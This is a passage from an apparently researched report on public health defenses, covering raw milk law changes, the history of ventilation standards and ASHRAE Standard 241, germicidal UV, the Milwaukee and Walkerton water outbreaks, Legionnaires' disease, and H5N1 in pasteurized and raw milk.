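Federal agencies pulled back on other measures besides the tracing rule. In April 2025 the Department of Agriculture withdrew a proposal to keep raw poultry with high levels of *Salmonella* off the market. The same month, the FDA suspended a program that checked the accuracy of laboratories testing milk, because it had lost staff. Dairies still had to pasteurize, but the suspension removed one check on whether the system was working.

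States have been loosening their raw milk laws. In 2025, raw milk sales were illegal in 18 states and legal under some conditions in 32, according to the National Agricultural Law Center's *Food Law in the States 2025 Update* (2025), which lists new laws in Arkansas, Utah and North Dakota that year. Arkansas tests milk from ordinary dairies for certain diseases but does not test raw milk for them, according to the University of Arkansas Cooperative Extension Service's *Arkansas Makes Big Changes to Raw Milk Sales Law*. WHYY's *Raw milk could save Delaware’s dairy industry* reports that Delaware had already legalized retail sales while the FDA was urging states to stop them because of bird flu in dairy cattle.

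In May 2026, Oklahoma raised its monthly cap on a farm's direct sales of raw milk from 100 gallons to 1,500 and let farmers advertise, according to The Daily Intake's *Oklahoma to Permit Expanded Raw Milk Sales* (2026). If each family buys a gallon a week, a farm can now supply about 350 families, up from about 23. Customers must still come to the farm. Utah dropped its permit requirement for farms that sell directly to consumers and now requires them only to notify the state, according to *Legislative Progress on Food Freedom Bills Show There Is Strength in Numbers* (2026) by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund, which campaigns for such laws. South Dakota passed a law allowing farmers to sell uninspected meat directly to consumers, but it will take effect only if federal law changes to permit it.

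By contrast, a North Carolina farm bill included a raw milk ban, but legislators removed the ban before the governor signed the bill in June 2026 (Weston 2026, *After removal of controversial measures, N.C. governor signs 2026 Farm Act*).

*He Profits Off Raw Milk That's Making People Sick* (Waldman, 2026) reports that more than 10 million Americans now drink raw milk and that Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has backed it. Regulators have linked the largest raw milk producer to more than a dozen recalls and outbreaks, yet it has escaped serious penalties. Pasteurization's success may partly explain raw milk's revival. Milk caused about a quarter of American food and water outbreaks as late as 1938 and now causes less than 1%, so few parents have seen the illness raw milk used to cause.

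Ten million people are about 3% of the population, so pasteurization still covers nearly everyone. But the people who choose raw milk are not always the ones at most risk, because children drink what their parents buy. In October 2026, the American Academy of Pediatrics renewed its call for a nationwide ban on raw milk (Waldman, 2026, *American Academy of Pediatrics Renews Call for Ban on Raw Milk*). Regulators had linked raw dairy products to outbreaks in nine states over the previous two years.

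## Adoption records for ventilation standards and air disinfection

Chlorination and pasteurization sometimes spread slowly, but few cities that adopted them gave them up for long. Ventilation standards, however, fell from the 30 cubic feet of outdoor air per minute per person that American engineers called for in 1895 to as little as 5 in 1981. Ultraviolet air disinfection was a promising invention in the 1930s but was nearly forgotten by the 1960s.

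### Ventilation rates since 1824

Recommended ventilation rates rose from 4 cubic feet a minute per person in 1824 to 30 in 1895, according to the National Academies. Thomas Tredgold, an English engineer, based the 1824 figure on the air needed to clear away exhaled carbon dioxide and moisture. Fear of infection strongly influenced the 1895 figure. John Shaw Billings, an American physician who advised on hospital design, believed that crowded, stuffy rooms spread tuberculosis, and in 1893 he recommended at least 30 cubic feet a minute and preferably 60.

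The American Society of Heating and Ventilating Engineers, a forerunner of today's ASHRAE, adopted 30 as its minimum two years later. By 1925, 22 of the 48 states required it in their codes. Water filtration spread at a similar pace, taking about thirty years to reach half of the large cities. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) reports that Chicago passed the first city ventilation ordinances for public buildings, workplaces and streetcars in 1910. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the city kept theaters and dance halls closed until their owners had renovated them.

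By then the reason for requiring 30 cubic feet a minute was weakening. Public health officials were coming to believe that diseases rarely spread through the air. Experiments in Germany and New York also suggested that people felt ill in stuffy rooms mainly because of heat and humidity, which buildings could control with less outdoor air. The main remaining reason for bringing in outdoor air was to control odor. In 1936 Constantin Yaglou and his colleagues at Harvard seated people in a test chamber, varied the airflow, and had judges walk in from clean air and rate the odor. The rate that kept the smell tolerable depended on how crowded the room was. Adults with 100 cubic feet of space each needed about 25 cubic feet of air a minute, and those with 500 needed only about 7. William Wells, also at Harvard in the 1930s, showed that microbes could float indoors for hours, but his work did not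 influence the new rates.

The American Standards Association required only 10 cubic feet a minute in 1946, according to The Energy Conservatory's *The ventilation roller coaster*. ASHRAE kept that figure in its first ventilation standard, Standard 62, in 1973. After the oil embargo made it expensive to heat and cool outdoor air, designers sealed buildings more tightly. The 1981 edition cut the minimum to 5 cubic feet a minute, or 20 in offices that allowed smoking. Office workers complained of headaches, fatigue and irritated eyes, and *The sick building syndrome* describes the lower rate as inadequate for health and comfort.

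Infection became part of the debate over ventilation standards again in 1988, when John Brundage and his colleagues reported that US Army recruits in modern, energy-efficient barracks had about 50% more feverish respiratory illness than recruits in older ones. Only 5% of the air supplied to the new barracks came from outdoors, compared with up to 40% in the old ones. At the same total supply of 36 cubic feet a minute per recruit, that would have meant 1.8 cubic feet of outdoor air in the new barracks and up to 14.4 in the old. The committee revising Standard 62 cited these figures in settling on a minimum of 15 cubic feet a minute per person in 1989. The barracks differed in other ways too, and recruits weren't randomly assigned to them, so the comparison can't show that 15 is the right number.

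The table applies each rate to the classroom from the transmission models, which holds 200 cubic meters of air and 21 people, one of whom gives off 25 quanta an hour for six hours.

| Year | Basis of the rate | Cubic feet a minute per person | eACH in the classroom | Infection risk for each other person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1824 | Exhaled carbon dioxide and moisture | 4 | 0.7 | 41% |
| 1895 | Infection | 30 | 5.4 | 7% |
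| 1946 | Odor and comfort | 10 | 1.8 | 19% |
| 1981 | Saving energy | 5 | 0.9 | 34% |
| 1989 | Comfort, with some evidence on infection | 15 | 2.7 | 13% |
| 2023 | Infection (Standard 241, classrooms) | 40, including filtered or disinfected air | 7.1 | 5% |

Cutting the design rate from 30 to 5 multiplied the dose by six and the risk by about five. The actual dose and risk in classrooms may have been higher or lower than these figures, because a design rate doesn't guarantee that the fans work or are left on.

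Since 2004 the standard has set one amount of air per person and another per square foot of floor. At typical occupancy, these add up to about 17 cubic feet a minute per person in an office and about 13 in a classroom, so the rates have barely changed since 1989. Allen (2024), in *Recommitting to Ventilation Standards for Healthy Indoor Air Quality*, complains that the rates have not been based on health for decades. The barracks study shows that this is slightly exaggerated, but the standard does aim for air that most occupants find acceptable, and they can't tell whether air carries a virus because they can't smell it.

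### What Standard 241 requires

ASHRAE's board approved work on its first standard for infectious aerosols in December 2022, after the White House asked for a national standard. The committee first met on 28 February 2023, and ASHRAE approved Standard 241 for publication 116 days later. Ashish Jha, then the White House's Covid-19 response coordinator, called it "one of the most important public health interventions I have seen in years".

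The standard sets a target for equivalent clean airflow, which is like eACH but measured per person. The target is 30 cubic feet a minute per person in offices, 40 in classrooms, 60 in restaurants and 80 in gyms, and it doubles where people sing or shout.

The example classroom needs 21 × 40 = 840 cubic feet a minute. Outdoor air at the 1989 rate supplies 315 of that. If the ventilation system also recirculates 600 through a filter that catches 70% of the particles, that counts as another 420, bringing the total to 735. The school could make up the missing 105 with a small portable air cleaner, a better filter or an ultraviolet lamp. This flexibility matters in old buildings, where bringing in more outdoor air may mean replacing the whole heating system.

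To comply, a building must also do the following:

- meet the ordinary minimum for outdoor air;
- use filters of at least grade MERV-A 11 if they are to count toward the target, a grade that testers measure after removing the filter's electrostatic charge;
- use only lamps, ionizers and other devices that have passed tests of both effectiveness and safety;
- keep a written readiness plan on site, train the operators, and run the fans whenever people are in the building.

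The testing rule addresses a problem buyers faced during Covid-19, when many companies sold air cleaners with little evidence that the devices removed microbes or didn't pollute the air with ozone.

The targets apply only in the standard's infection risk management mode. A public health official, the owner or an occupant decides when to turn it on. ASHRAE advises against running it all the time because it may use more energy and because the risk of infection varies widely. Those reasons are sensible for winter influenza, but with an engineered pathogen, waiting to turn the mode on loses much of the benefit of a passive defense, because the building would give only ordinary protection until somebody noticed the outbreak. An owner can avoid this by leaving the mode on, but the standard doesn't require it.

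Standard 241 also deals only with long-range transmission, through the shared air of a room, and not with infection at close range.

### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

ASHRAE is a private engineering society and can't compel anyone to follow its standards. Its ventilation standards usually become law through model building codes. An organization such as the International Code Council copies the ventilation rates into a model code, sometimes with changes. A state or city then adopts that code by statute or ordinance, often after amending it. The local building department checks the plans for a new building against the adopted code before it issues a permit.

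A standard can gain force even where no code requires it. BuildingGreen, a publication for architects and builders, explained that courts treated the 1989 edition of Standard 62 as the "standard-of-care", the level of competence a designer must meet to avoid being found negligent. An engineer who ignored it risked losing a lawsuit. Owners can also write a standard into their own contracts.

The committee wrote Standard 241 in language that a code could adopt directly. ASHRAE notes that local authorities can decide when the standard's protections are compulsory, and that owners can use them at other times, such as influenza season. But when Bodenschatz described the standard to an engineering firm's clients in *ASHRAE’s new standard aims to reduce the risk of airborne disease*, no jurisdiction had adopted it as code. In July 2026, three years after publication, ASHRAE was still offering a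 free introductory course that ended with plans for adoption.

One obstacle to adoption is that Standard 241 gives rates for 25 types of space that don't match the types in the ordinary ventilation standards a building must meet first (English and Zaatari, 2025, *Bridging the Gaps*). A designer may therefore have to guess which rate applies to a room. ASHRAE could fix this in a revision, but it would have much more difficulty fixing the larger problem, which is that codes mostly govern construction. According to ASHRAE's own presentation on Standard 241, most buildings face little regulation of their air once people move in, and this leads to lax maintenance.

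### Why ultraviolet light stalled

In 1936 the surgeon Deryl Hart installed germicidal lamps in operating rooms at Duke University, and he later reported that the infection rate after clean operations had fallen from 11.62% to 0.24%. *The History of Ultraviolet Germicidal Irradiation for Air Disinfection* (Reed 2010) also describes infant wards where lamps seemed to cut infections by half or more. These findings, together with Wells's measles results, led the American Medical Association's Council on Physical Therapy to accept the lamps for disinfection in 1943.

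The disappointing school trials in New York and Southall then greatly reduced interest in irradiation. The British researchers concluded in 1954 that their results "would not appear to justify wide use of irradiation". The forum post *Why are we not using upper-room ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) more?* cites the engineer Wladyslaw Kowalski's view that this report was central to the loss of interest. Few readers seem to have taken into account that the children also mixed outside class. Favorable results didn't reverse the decline. During the 1957 influenza pandemic, 1.9% of patients in a veterans' hospital building with upper-room lamps caught influenza, compared with 18.9% in one without them, but this was a single outbreak in two non-randomized groups.

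Reed lists other reasons. Doctors had new antibiotics for tuberculosis and hoped that vaccines would deal with the common viruses. (The measles vaccine didn't arrive until 1963, nine years after the British report.) People worried that the lamps might harm skin and eyes, produce ozone, fail in humid air and need too much upkeep. Sources still disagree about safety. Works in Progress' *The death rays that guard life* blames the older 254-nanometer lamps for skin irritation and cancer, while Reed calls the long-term risk negligible compared with that of ordinary sunlight.

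#### The rejection of airborne transmission

Most public health officials also believed that airborne infection, which the lamps were meant to prevent, was very rare. In 1910 Charles Chapin, the health officer of Providence, Rhode Island, argued that people caught most infections by touch or from large droplets sprayed at close range. He had good reason to distrust older ideas about bad air, because researchers had recently shown that cholera and malaria spread in other ways. He also found that people who believed the air itself carried disease wouldn't bother to avoid contact with the sick.

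According to Jimenez and colleagues, he mistakenly treated infection at close range as proof that droplets spread disease. Exhaled particles that float are also most concentrated near the person who exhales them, so airborne diseases spread most easily at close range too. Alexander Langmuir, who led epidemiology at the agency that became the CDC, made the same mistake. During the Second World War, he and his colleagues found that recruits in less crowded barracks fell ill less often, and they took this as evidence for droplets, although it fits airborne spread equally well. As late as 1951, Langmuir wrote that nobody had proved airborne infection to be an important natural route.

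Wells complained in 1945 that society had invested in clean water and food but had done nothing comparable for air. His guinea pig experiments with Riley finally won acceptance in 1962 that tuberculosis is airborne. Measles and chickenpox were not accepted as airborne until the 1980s. On 28 March 2020, the World Health Organization declared that the Covid-19 virus was not airborne and called the contrary claim misinformation. It did not plainly describe both short-range and long-range airborne spread on its website until December 2021.

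Jimenez and several of his coauthors had argued with the WHO about Covid-19, so they are not neutral about the dispute, but the dates they give are a matter of record. They also suggest a motive for not admitting that a disease is airborne, one that Haddon would have recognized. Handwashing and keeping a distance leave the work to individuals, whereas admitting airborne spread puts pressure on governments to pay for better ventilation.

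The timing suggests that this doctrine was not the main obstacle for every disease. Tuberculosis was officially accepted as airborne from 1962, yet hospitals showed little interest in lamps until cases began rising again in 1985 and drug-resistant strains appeared. Effective drugs probably did more than the doctrine to keep lamps from being used against tuberculosis. The doctrine probably mattered more for influenza and measles, because researchers who accepted it had little reason to ask why the school trials had failed.

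The revival was slow as well. Many clinics and shelters had ceilings too low for upper-room lamps, and engineers had no agreed specifications for installing them. From 1997 to 2004, researchers ran a placebo-controlled trial of the lamps in 14 homeless shelters in six American cities, but tuberculosis had already declined so far that too few residents became infected to show whether the lamps worked. The CDC published its first full guide to upper-room ultraviolet in 2009, 72 years after Wells put lamps in classrooms, and the guide covered only tuberculosis in health care buildings.

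### Air policy and installed systems in 2025 and 2026

The largest US federal effort is a research program run by ARPA-H, a health agency modeled on the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. It is paying four teams to build systems that detect microbes and allergens indoors and respond by adding ventilation or disinfection. SEJ's *Buildings May Soon Have ‘Immune Systems’ That Fight Airborne Disease* (2026) reports spending of $150 million. ARPA-H's *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality* gives a figure of up to $156 million over five years, and each team must meet milestones to receive its share.

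| Lead organization | Sensor | Where the team will test it |
|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | CRISPR reactions in tiny droplets | Emergency departments in Minnesota, Arizona and Florida |
| Poppy Health | Electrical signal when it recognizes a target microbe's genes | 60 schools across the country |
| SafeTraces | PCR tests for many microbes on one chip | Military medical centers |
| Virginia Tech | Small antibodies that bind to particular microbes and allergens | Daycare centers |

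Nine months after the awards, the teams had prototypes to demonstrate but had not yet installed them in those buildings. ARPA-H's targets are a 25% reduction in respiratory illness among the people who use the buildings and a 10% return on investment. The care home trials suggest that 25% is ambitious, and that a trial would need hundreds of homes to reliably detect a reduction that size. The teams will collect up to four years of data, which should make a reduction easier to detect.

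Like the PCR tests for Covid-19, these sensors detect only targets chosen in advance. If a building's air were cleaned only after such a sensor detected something, a new pathogen might trigger no response at all. Running the fans, filters and lamps at a good level regardless of the sensor's readings avoids this problem.

*Ending respiratory infections* (Ransohoff, Petty and Sok, 2026) announces Intercept, a $500 million philanthropic fund for air cleaning and for drugs or vaccines that prevent many respiratory infections at once. It compares today's colds and influenza to the waterborne diseases of a century ago. 3BL Media's *Global Commission on Healthy Indoor Air Launches* announces a framework from more than 200 commissioners in over 40 countries for governments and businesses, though the commission cannot make anyone follow it.

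#### Laws and bills

Legislation has been modest. In 2024, US Representatives Paul Tonko, a Democrat, and Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican, introduced the Indoor Air Quality and Healthy Schools Act, which would have directed the EPA to assess the air in schools and write voluntary guidelines. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing it. A 2022 California law goes further, requiring public schools to meet the state's current minimum ventilation rates and to install MERV-13 filters where feasible. But a school whose existing system can't deliver the current rate only has to meet the rate that applied when the system got its building permit, so the requirement may be weakest for the rooms with the worst equipment.

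In the same year, Belgium passed a broader law covering restaurants, gyms and other enclosed places open to the public. It provides for visible air quality meters, a risk assessment and an improvement plan. In Australia, *Healthy indoor air is our fundamental need* calls for enforceable national standards.

#### Limits and approval for far-UVC

Far-UVC has two competing exposure limits. In 2022 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists, whose limits many US employers follow, raised its eight-hour limits at 222 nanometers to 161 mJ/cm² for the eyes and 479 mJ/cm² for the skin, well above the international guideline's 23 mJ/cm². Using the American eye limit instead of the international one would raise the bench estimate for the coronavirus OC43 from 17 eACH to about 120. An installer's choice of limit can therefore matter more than the choice of lamp. Using the higher limit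 would also raise ozone about sevenfold.

Neither limit is a law in itself, and no federal workplace rule sets a limit for ultraviolet light. The EPA classes germicidal lamps as pesticide devices. It can act against false claims about them, but it doesn't review evidence that they work before they are sold, although it does for chemical disinfectants. The Food and Drug Administration oversees radiation from lamps and reviews lamps sold as medical devices. A school can therefore legally buy far-UVC lamps even if no agency has confirmed that they will clean the air in its classrooms.

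#### What buildings have installed

Figures on coverage are scarce. In a CDC survey of American public schools in early 2022, 38.5% said they had replaced or upgraded their heating and ventilation systems, and 28.2% used HEPA filters in classrooms. Many more had taken low-cost steps such as opening windows (67.2%) or inspecting existing equipment (70.5%). Schools had large sums of federal pandemic aid at the time, and an "upgrade" could have been anything from one new unit to a whole system. It is also unclear from the survey how many filters are still running. There seems to be no public register of upper-room or far-UVC lamps. The 60 schools in the ARPA-H program are fewer than one in a thousand American public schools.

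### Why air lags behind water

One company made Jersey City's entire water supply safer by building a chlorination plant. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, but no utility delivers air to its roughly 5.9 million commercial buildings and more than 140 million homes, so each owner has to choose equipment that fits the building and then maintain it.

Having many owners doesn't necessarily prevent a measure from being adopted. A city's milk came from thousands of farms, but most of it passed through far fewer dealers' plants. Air doesn't pass through a similarly small number of facilities.

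The building stock changes slowly as well. ASHRAE's *Standard 62.1-2022* applies to new buildings, additions and certain changes to existing ones, whereas chlorine reached old houses as soon as it reached the water main. If owners built or thoroughly renovated 1.5% of buildings a year, a strict new code would cover about 14% of buildings after ten years. If those buildings accounted for 14% of transmission and the code cut transmission in them by 80%, R would fall by only about 11%.

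There is also no routine test for whether a room's air is safe, as there is for water and milk. *Healthy indoor air is our fundamental need* says that routine measurement of pathogens in shared indoor air isn't feasible, so regulators need a substitute. Carbon dioxide is the usual one, since people exhale it along with any microbes and a meter costs little. But filters and ultraviolet light don't remove carbon dioxide, so a classroom with excellent filters could have the same reading as one with none. Standard 241 includes a test in which technicians release harmless particles and measure how fast the particles disappear. This measures air cleaning more directly, but it requires a technician to visit, and a test with ordinary particles doesn't detect disinfection by ultraviolet light.

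Much of the benefit also goes to people who don't pay. When a landlord buys filters, the tenant's staff take fewer sick days. People outside the building benefit too. With an R of 1.5, preventing ten infections in an office prevents about fifteen more in the next round and twenty-two in the one after, mostly among relatives, fellow passengers and others who have never been in the building. A city waterworks could spread its costs over everyone who drank the water, but an office can't charge the outsiders it protects.

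Hospitals are a partial exception. Jimenez and colleagues note that many clinical areas in modern hospitals have high standards of ventilation and filtration, although older buildings often still rely on windows. Hospitals have their own engineers, face regular inspections, and have to treat the patients who catch infections on their wards.

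## Outbreaks where installed defenses held or failed

In the adoption records, a city counts as protected from the day it starts treating its water, but treatment can fail decades later. Milwaukee began chlorinating its water in 1910 and filtering it in 1939, but in 1993 its tap water made hundreds of thousands of people ill.

### Milwaukee, 1993

*Cryptosporidium* survives ordinary chlorination, so only Milwaukee's filters could stop it. From 23 March 1993, the water leaving the city's southern treatment plant became much cloudier, a sign that the filters were letting more particles through, and the parasite passed through with them. The city told people to boil their water on 7 April, 15 days after the cloudiness rose, and closed the plant two days later. *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (1994) estimates that 403,000 people had watery diarrhea, typically for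 nine days.

That estimate comes from a telephone survey, and people who have heard about an outbreak may be more likely to recall having diarrhea. But even if the survey overcounted heavily, Milwaukee's outbreak was far larger than the 29 other American drinking water outbreaks of 1993 and 1994, which the CDC says made 2,366 people ill in total. Estimates of deaths vary more. *Cryptosporidiosis*, a recent review, gives more than 100, while a study of death certificates counted 54 over the following two years, mostly among people with AIDS.

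The plant's operators could see the cloudiness rising, but the water still met the federal standards of the time, so no rule required them to act. Doctors didn't raise the alarm either, because laboratories seldom looked for *Cryptosporidium* unless someone asked. The Encyclopedia of Milwaukee cites a local newspaper headline from 6 April, two weeks into the outbreak, that read "Raging Virus Hits Hard at Area Schools".

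Waiting for patients to turn up would have been slow even with better testing. *The Elderly and Waterborne Cryptosporidium Infection* (Naumova, Egorov and colleagues, 2003) found that older people's hospital visits rose five to six days after the water became cloudy. Cloudiness was therefore the earliest warning available, by nearly a week. A second wave, about 40% of the extra cases in this age group, peaked at 13 days, possibly because the first people to fall ill infected others.

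*Waterborne Cryptosporidiosis Threat Addressed*, a 1995 CDC notice, lists outbreaks from town water before Milwaukee's, in Texas in 1984, Georgia in 1987 and Oregon in 1992. The Georgia outbreak, like Milwaukee's, came through a filtered supply. Of these outbreaks, only Milwaukee's, the largest, led to national rules. In *Cryptosporidium in Milwaukees water supply caused widespread illness* (Healio, 2012), an investigator who had worked on the outbreak called it a good example of how such investigations shape long-term policy. Milwaukee itself improved its filters, moved an intake farther out into Lake Michigan and added ozone, which kills *Cryptosporidium*, as a second barrier.

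### Walkerton, 2000

Unlike Milwaukee's plant, the one in Walkerton, an Ontario town of about 4,800 people, was not working as the rules required. *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry* (O'Connor, 2002) traces the outbreak to manure that a farmer had spread near a shallow well, following accepted practice. After days of heavy rain, *Campylobacter* and *E. coli* O157:H7, the strain from the Jack in the Box hamburgers, entered the well on or shortly after 12 May 2000. More than 2,300 people fell ill, 27 developed a dangerous kidney complication and seven died.

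Workers at the town's utility were supposed to measure the chlorine remaining in the water every day. For more than 20 years they had skipped the test on most days and made up figures for the log. They also routinely added too little chlorine. On 13 May the foreman visited the well and again made up a reading. O'Connor concludes that a real test would almost certainly have found no chlorine left.

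On 17 May a laboratory told the general manager, Stan Koebel, that water samples contained *E. coli*. When health officials called two days later about sick children, he said he thought the water was okay. He was hiding that he had run a different well without a chlorinator, though that well turned out not to have caused the outbreak. The officials believed him, partly because they associated O157:H7 with hamburgers and knew of no *E. coli* outbreak from a treated water system in North America. On 21 May, nine days after the contamination probably began, they told people to boil their water. O’Connor estimates that an honest answer on 19 May would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses.

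In both towns, people looked for another cause first. This is reasonable when treated water has been safe for decades, but a good record can lengthen the delay when the treatment does fail.

Koebel and his staff thought the untreated water was safe and often drank it themselves, and residents sometimes pressed him to use less chlorine because they disliked the taste. He did not intend to harm anyone and did not know that *E. coli* could kill. Several of the provincial environment officers who oversaw such systems did not know this either.

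The regulator's failures mattered more than his, at least to whether the outbreak happened at all. The province knew when it approved the well in 1979 that surface contamination could reach it. In 1994 it began to call for continuous chlorine and cloudiness monitors at wells of this kind, but it never checked which existing wells needed them. O'Connor finds that such monitors would have prevented the outbreak by sounding an alarm and probably shutting off the pump. Honest daily tests would have made the outbreak smaller but would not have prevented it.

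Ontario afterward turned its treatment guidelines into binding rules, tightened operator training and made laboratories report bad results directly to health officials.

### Legionnaires' disease

Some building equipment can spread infection if its owner neglects it. Legionnaires' disease is a pneumonia that people catch mainly by breathing in mist containing *Legionella* bacteria. It almost never passes from one person to another, so an outbreak usually lasts as long as the equipment keeps producing contaminated mist.

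Many large air-conditioning systems shed heat through a cooling tower, where air blows through falling water and some of the water drifts away as fine droplets. Owners add disinfectant to the water, but if they let the dosing or cleaning lapse, bacteria can multiply in it and the droplets can carry them to people several streets away.

Legionnaires' disease got its name from an American Legion convention at a Philadelphia hotel in July 1976, after which 221 people fell ill and 34 died. Investigators suspected the hotel's cooling system but never proved it. The CDC took about six months to identify the bacterium. Researchers then tested stored blood samples and found that the bacterium had also caused an unexplained outbreak at a Washington psychiatric hospital in 1965, so building systems had been spreading the disease for at least eleven years before anyone knew it existed.

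Outbreaks of Legionnaires' disease continued after its cause was discovered. In the summer of 2015, a hotel's cooling tower in the South Bronx spread the disease to 138 people, 16 of whom died. New York City had no register of its cooling towers, so inspectors first had to find them. Within weeks the city passed a law requiring owners to register, inspect and test the towers. The law drew on a voluntary *Legionella* standard that ASHRAE had published that June, which made the standard binding in about two months.

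During a second, smaller Bronx outbreak that September, inspectors found *Legionella* in 15 towers whose owners had disinfected them less than two months before. Ten years later, an outbreak in Central Harlem made 114 people ill and killed seven. By then the city was inspecting far fewer towers than it had in 2017. It responded by requiring owners to test every month instead of every three months.

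Filters and germicidal lamps don't spray water, so they don't create this hazard. But a program to improve the air in millions of buildings would give millions of owners more equipment to maintain, and such equipment can easily stop working as intended. Staff in English care homes, for example, accidentally put air filters into sleep mode while wiping them.

### Backup barriers and faster alarms

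Engineers guard against failures like these with several barriers, such as a protected source, a filter and a disinfectant. How much a second barrier helps depends heavily on how quickly staff notice that one has failed.

Suppose a plant has two barriers, either of which is enough to keep the water safe. Each fails once a year, at a random time, and stays down for d days until somebody notices, so each is down for d/365 of the year. If the failures are independent, both are down at once for (d/365)² of the year, or d²/365 days.

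| Time before staff notice a failure | One barrier: unsafe time per year | Two barriers: unsafe time per year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | 15 days | 15 hours |
| 1 day | 1 day | 4 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | less than a second |

Halving the time it takes to notice a failed barrier halves the unsafe time when there is one barrier and cuts it to a quarter when there are two. Monitoring therefore helps more when there is a backup. A backup that nobody checks adds little protection, because it could be out of action for a year without anyone noticing.

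The estimates in the last column are too optimistic because real failures are seldom independent. In Walkerton, the same few people added the chlorine, tested for it and kept the log, so the treatment and the check on it failed together. Automatic monitors, outside laboratories and surprise inspections help because they don't depend on the same people.

Records of illness can also help detect contaminated water. After *Cryptosporidium* in the tap water made about 27,000 people ill in Östersund, Sweden, in late 2010, researchers compared calls to a health advice line with the areas that each waterworks supplied. *Early outbreak detection by linking health advice line calls* shows that this method could have detected the outbreak early. It can't give a warning until people are ill, so it can only supplement an alarm at the waterworks.

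### H5N1 influenza in milk, from 2024

The spread of H5N1 bird flu to American dairy cows was an unexpected test of pasteurization. The virus probably passed from wild birds to cattle in late 2023, but nobody reported it in a herd until March 2024. Cows weren't considered a usual host for this kind of influenza, and the first sick cows had only vague symptoms. Infected cows can shed large amounts of virus in their milk, sometimes while looking healthy.

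Researchers soon bought milk in shops and tested it for the virus's genetic material, RNA.

| Date and place | Retail samples | Share with viral RNA |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024, 17 US states | 297 | 20% |
| April–May 2024, 13 US states | 168 | 36% |
| April–May 2024, Ontario | 117 | 0% |
| June–July 2024, United States | 167 | 17% |
| December 2024–January 2025, 25 US states | 477 | 7% |

The Ontario figure comes from *Screening of retail milk in Ontario* (Blais-Savoie, Yim and colleagues, 2025). The 13-state and 25-state surveys come from *Retail Milk Monitoring of Influenza A(H5N1) in Dairy Cattle, United States, 2024–2025* (Tarbuck, Franks and colleagues, 2026). The FDA ran the other two surveys, and *Risk of infection of dairy cattle in the EU* reports their results.

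Viral RNA survives pasteurization, so a positive test for it doesn't mean the milk can infect anyone. Researchers looked for live virus by putting milk into eggs, cell cultures or mice, where even a little would multiply. They found none in pasteurized products. The FDA's two surveys covered 464 products, including cheese, butter and ice cream, according to its *Investigation of Avian Influenza A (H5N1) Virus in Dairy Cattle*.

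The RNA did show that the outbreak was much larger than official counts suggested. When Tarbuck and colleagues found it in 36% of their samples, farms had reported infections in less than 0.1% of herds. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a carton mixes milk from many cows, but five of the states with positive milk had reported no infected herds when the sampling began. The later fall to 7% was not uniform across states. Positive samples disappeared in Texas, where 27 of 33 had been positive, but rose in California from none of three to 33 of 55.

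#### How large the safety margin was

In *Inactivation of highly pathogenic avian influenza virus*, Spackman, Anderson and colleagues tested 275 samples of raw milk from farm storage tanks in four affected states to measure how much virus pasteurizers had to inactivate. More than half contained viral RNA, and 39 contained live virus, on average about 3,000 egg-infecting doses per milliliter. The samples came from areas with known outbreaks, so they don't represent the national milk supply.

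The researchers then added much more virus than that to raw milk and ran it through a small version of a commercial pasteurizer at the standard 72 °C for 15 seconds. They recovered no live virus in any run. The amount of live virus had already fallen by at least 5.8 logs while the milk was still warming to 72 °C. From the heating rate, they calculated that the full process would achieve a reduction of more than 12 logs, which they could not measure directly because no test could start with enough virus. The average tank sample needed a reduction of about 3.5 logs and the worst needed 6.3, so the calculated margin was large even for the worst.

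Earlier laboratory tests had been less reassuring. Two groups heated small tubes of milk to 72 °C and still found some live virus after 15 seconds when the milk had contained a lot of it at the start. They used PCR machines, which don't reproduce the flow and gradual heating of a dairy. *Pasteurisation temperatures effectively inactivate influenza A viruses in milk*, by contrast, found that several influenza viruses became undetectable before the standard pasteurisation times were up. The negative shop samples are also reassuring, because they came from ordinary dairies during normal production.

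This is good evidence for the pathogen-agnostic argument. Dairies already heated milk for reasons unrelated to influenza, and about 99% of the commercial supply comes from farms that follow the national milk ordinance. Customers probably had the same protection during the months when nobody knew the virus was in the herds as they did after its discovery, and dairies didn't have to redesign the process.

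Pasteurization protected only people who drank the milk. Farm workers still handled infected cows and raw milk, and H5N1 kept moving between herds. The government ordered tests of dairy cattle crossing state lines in April 2024, and that December it began the National Milk Testing Strategy, which APHIS runs. *New bird flu cases appear in dairy herds* (Hassanein, 2026) reports that the virus had reached more than 1,200 herds in 22 states by November 2026. A dairy worker in Washington State died that month, the third American death from H5N1. State officials are now asking for a cattle vaccine.

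### Raw milk and fading support

People who drink raw milk had no such protection. *Stability of influenza viruses in the milk of cows and sheep* found that influenza viruses stayed infectious in refrigerated milk for more than a week, and *The emergence of highly pathogenic avian influenza H5N1 in dairy cattle* reports that mice fell ill after researchers fed them raw milk from an infected cow. Cats on farms died after drinking such milk. In November 2024, California officials found the virus in raw milk on sale in shops, and the producer recalled it. Aging raw milk cheese for 60 days, which federal rules accept in place of pasteurization, did not reliably remove the virus in experiments at Cornell University.

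Whether people can catch H5N1 by drinking milk is still uncertain. The FDA said during the outbreak that it did not know, and it knew of no illnesses from aged raw cheese. So nobody knows how many infections pasteurization prevented, and the number could be zero or very large.

The outbreak did not deter buyers. Weekly raw milk sales in the spring of 2024 were at least a fifth higher than a year earlier, according to the market research firm NielsenIQ. *Push for raw milk intensifies across the US* (Ungar and Aleccia, 2026) counts more than three dozen state bills supporting raw milk, after at least five outbreaks of illness from it within a year. *Raw milk market thrives in Idaho despite bacteria outbreak* (Paterson, 2026) reports that demand in the state stayed strong even though two outbreaks in 2026 made more than 100 people ill and put 11 in hospital.

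Pasteurization's success can explain only part of this demand, since milk had been safe for decades before the recent surge, and internet influencers now promote raw milk. The link between success and neglect is easier to see among the officials responsible for upkeep. Ontario's environment ministry inspected Walkerton's water in 1991, 1995 and 1998. The last inspection found *E. coli* in treated water and too little chlorine, but there had been no outbreak, and the ministry accepted the utility's promise to improve. O'Connor concludes that the ministry's shrinking budget made it less likely to discover the false readings. When people began to fall ill two years later, the ministry had not scheduled another inspection.

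## What the defenses cost and who pays

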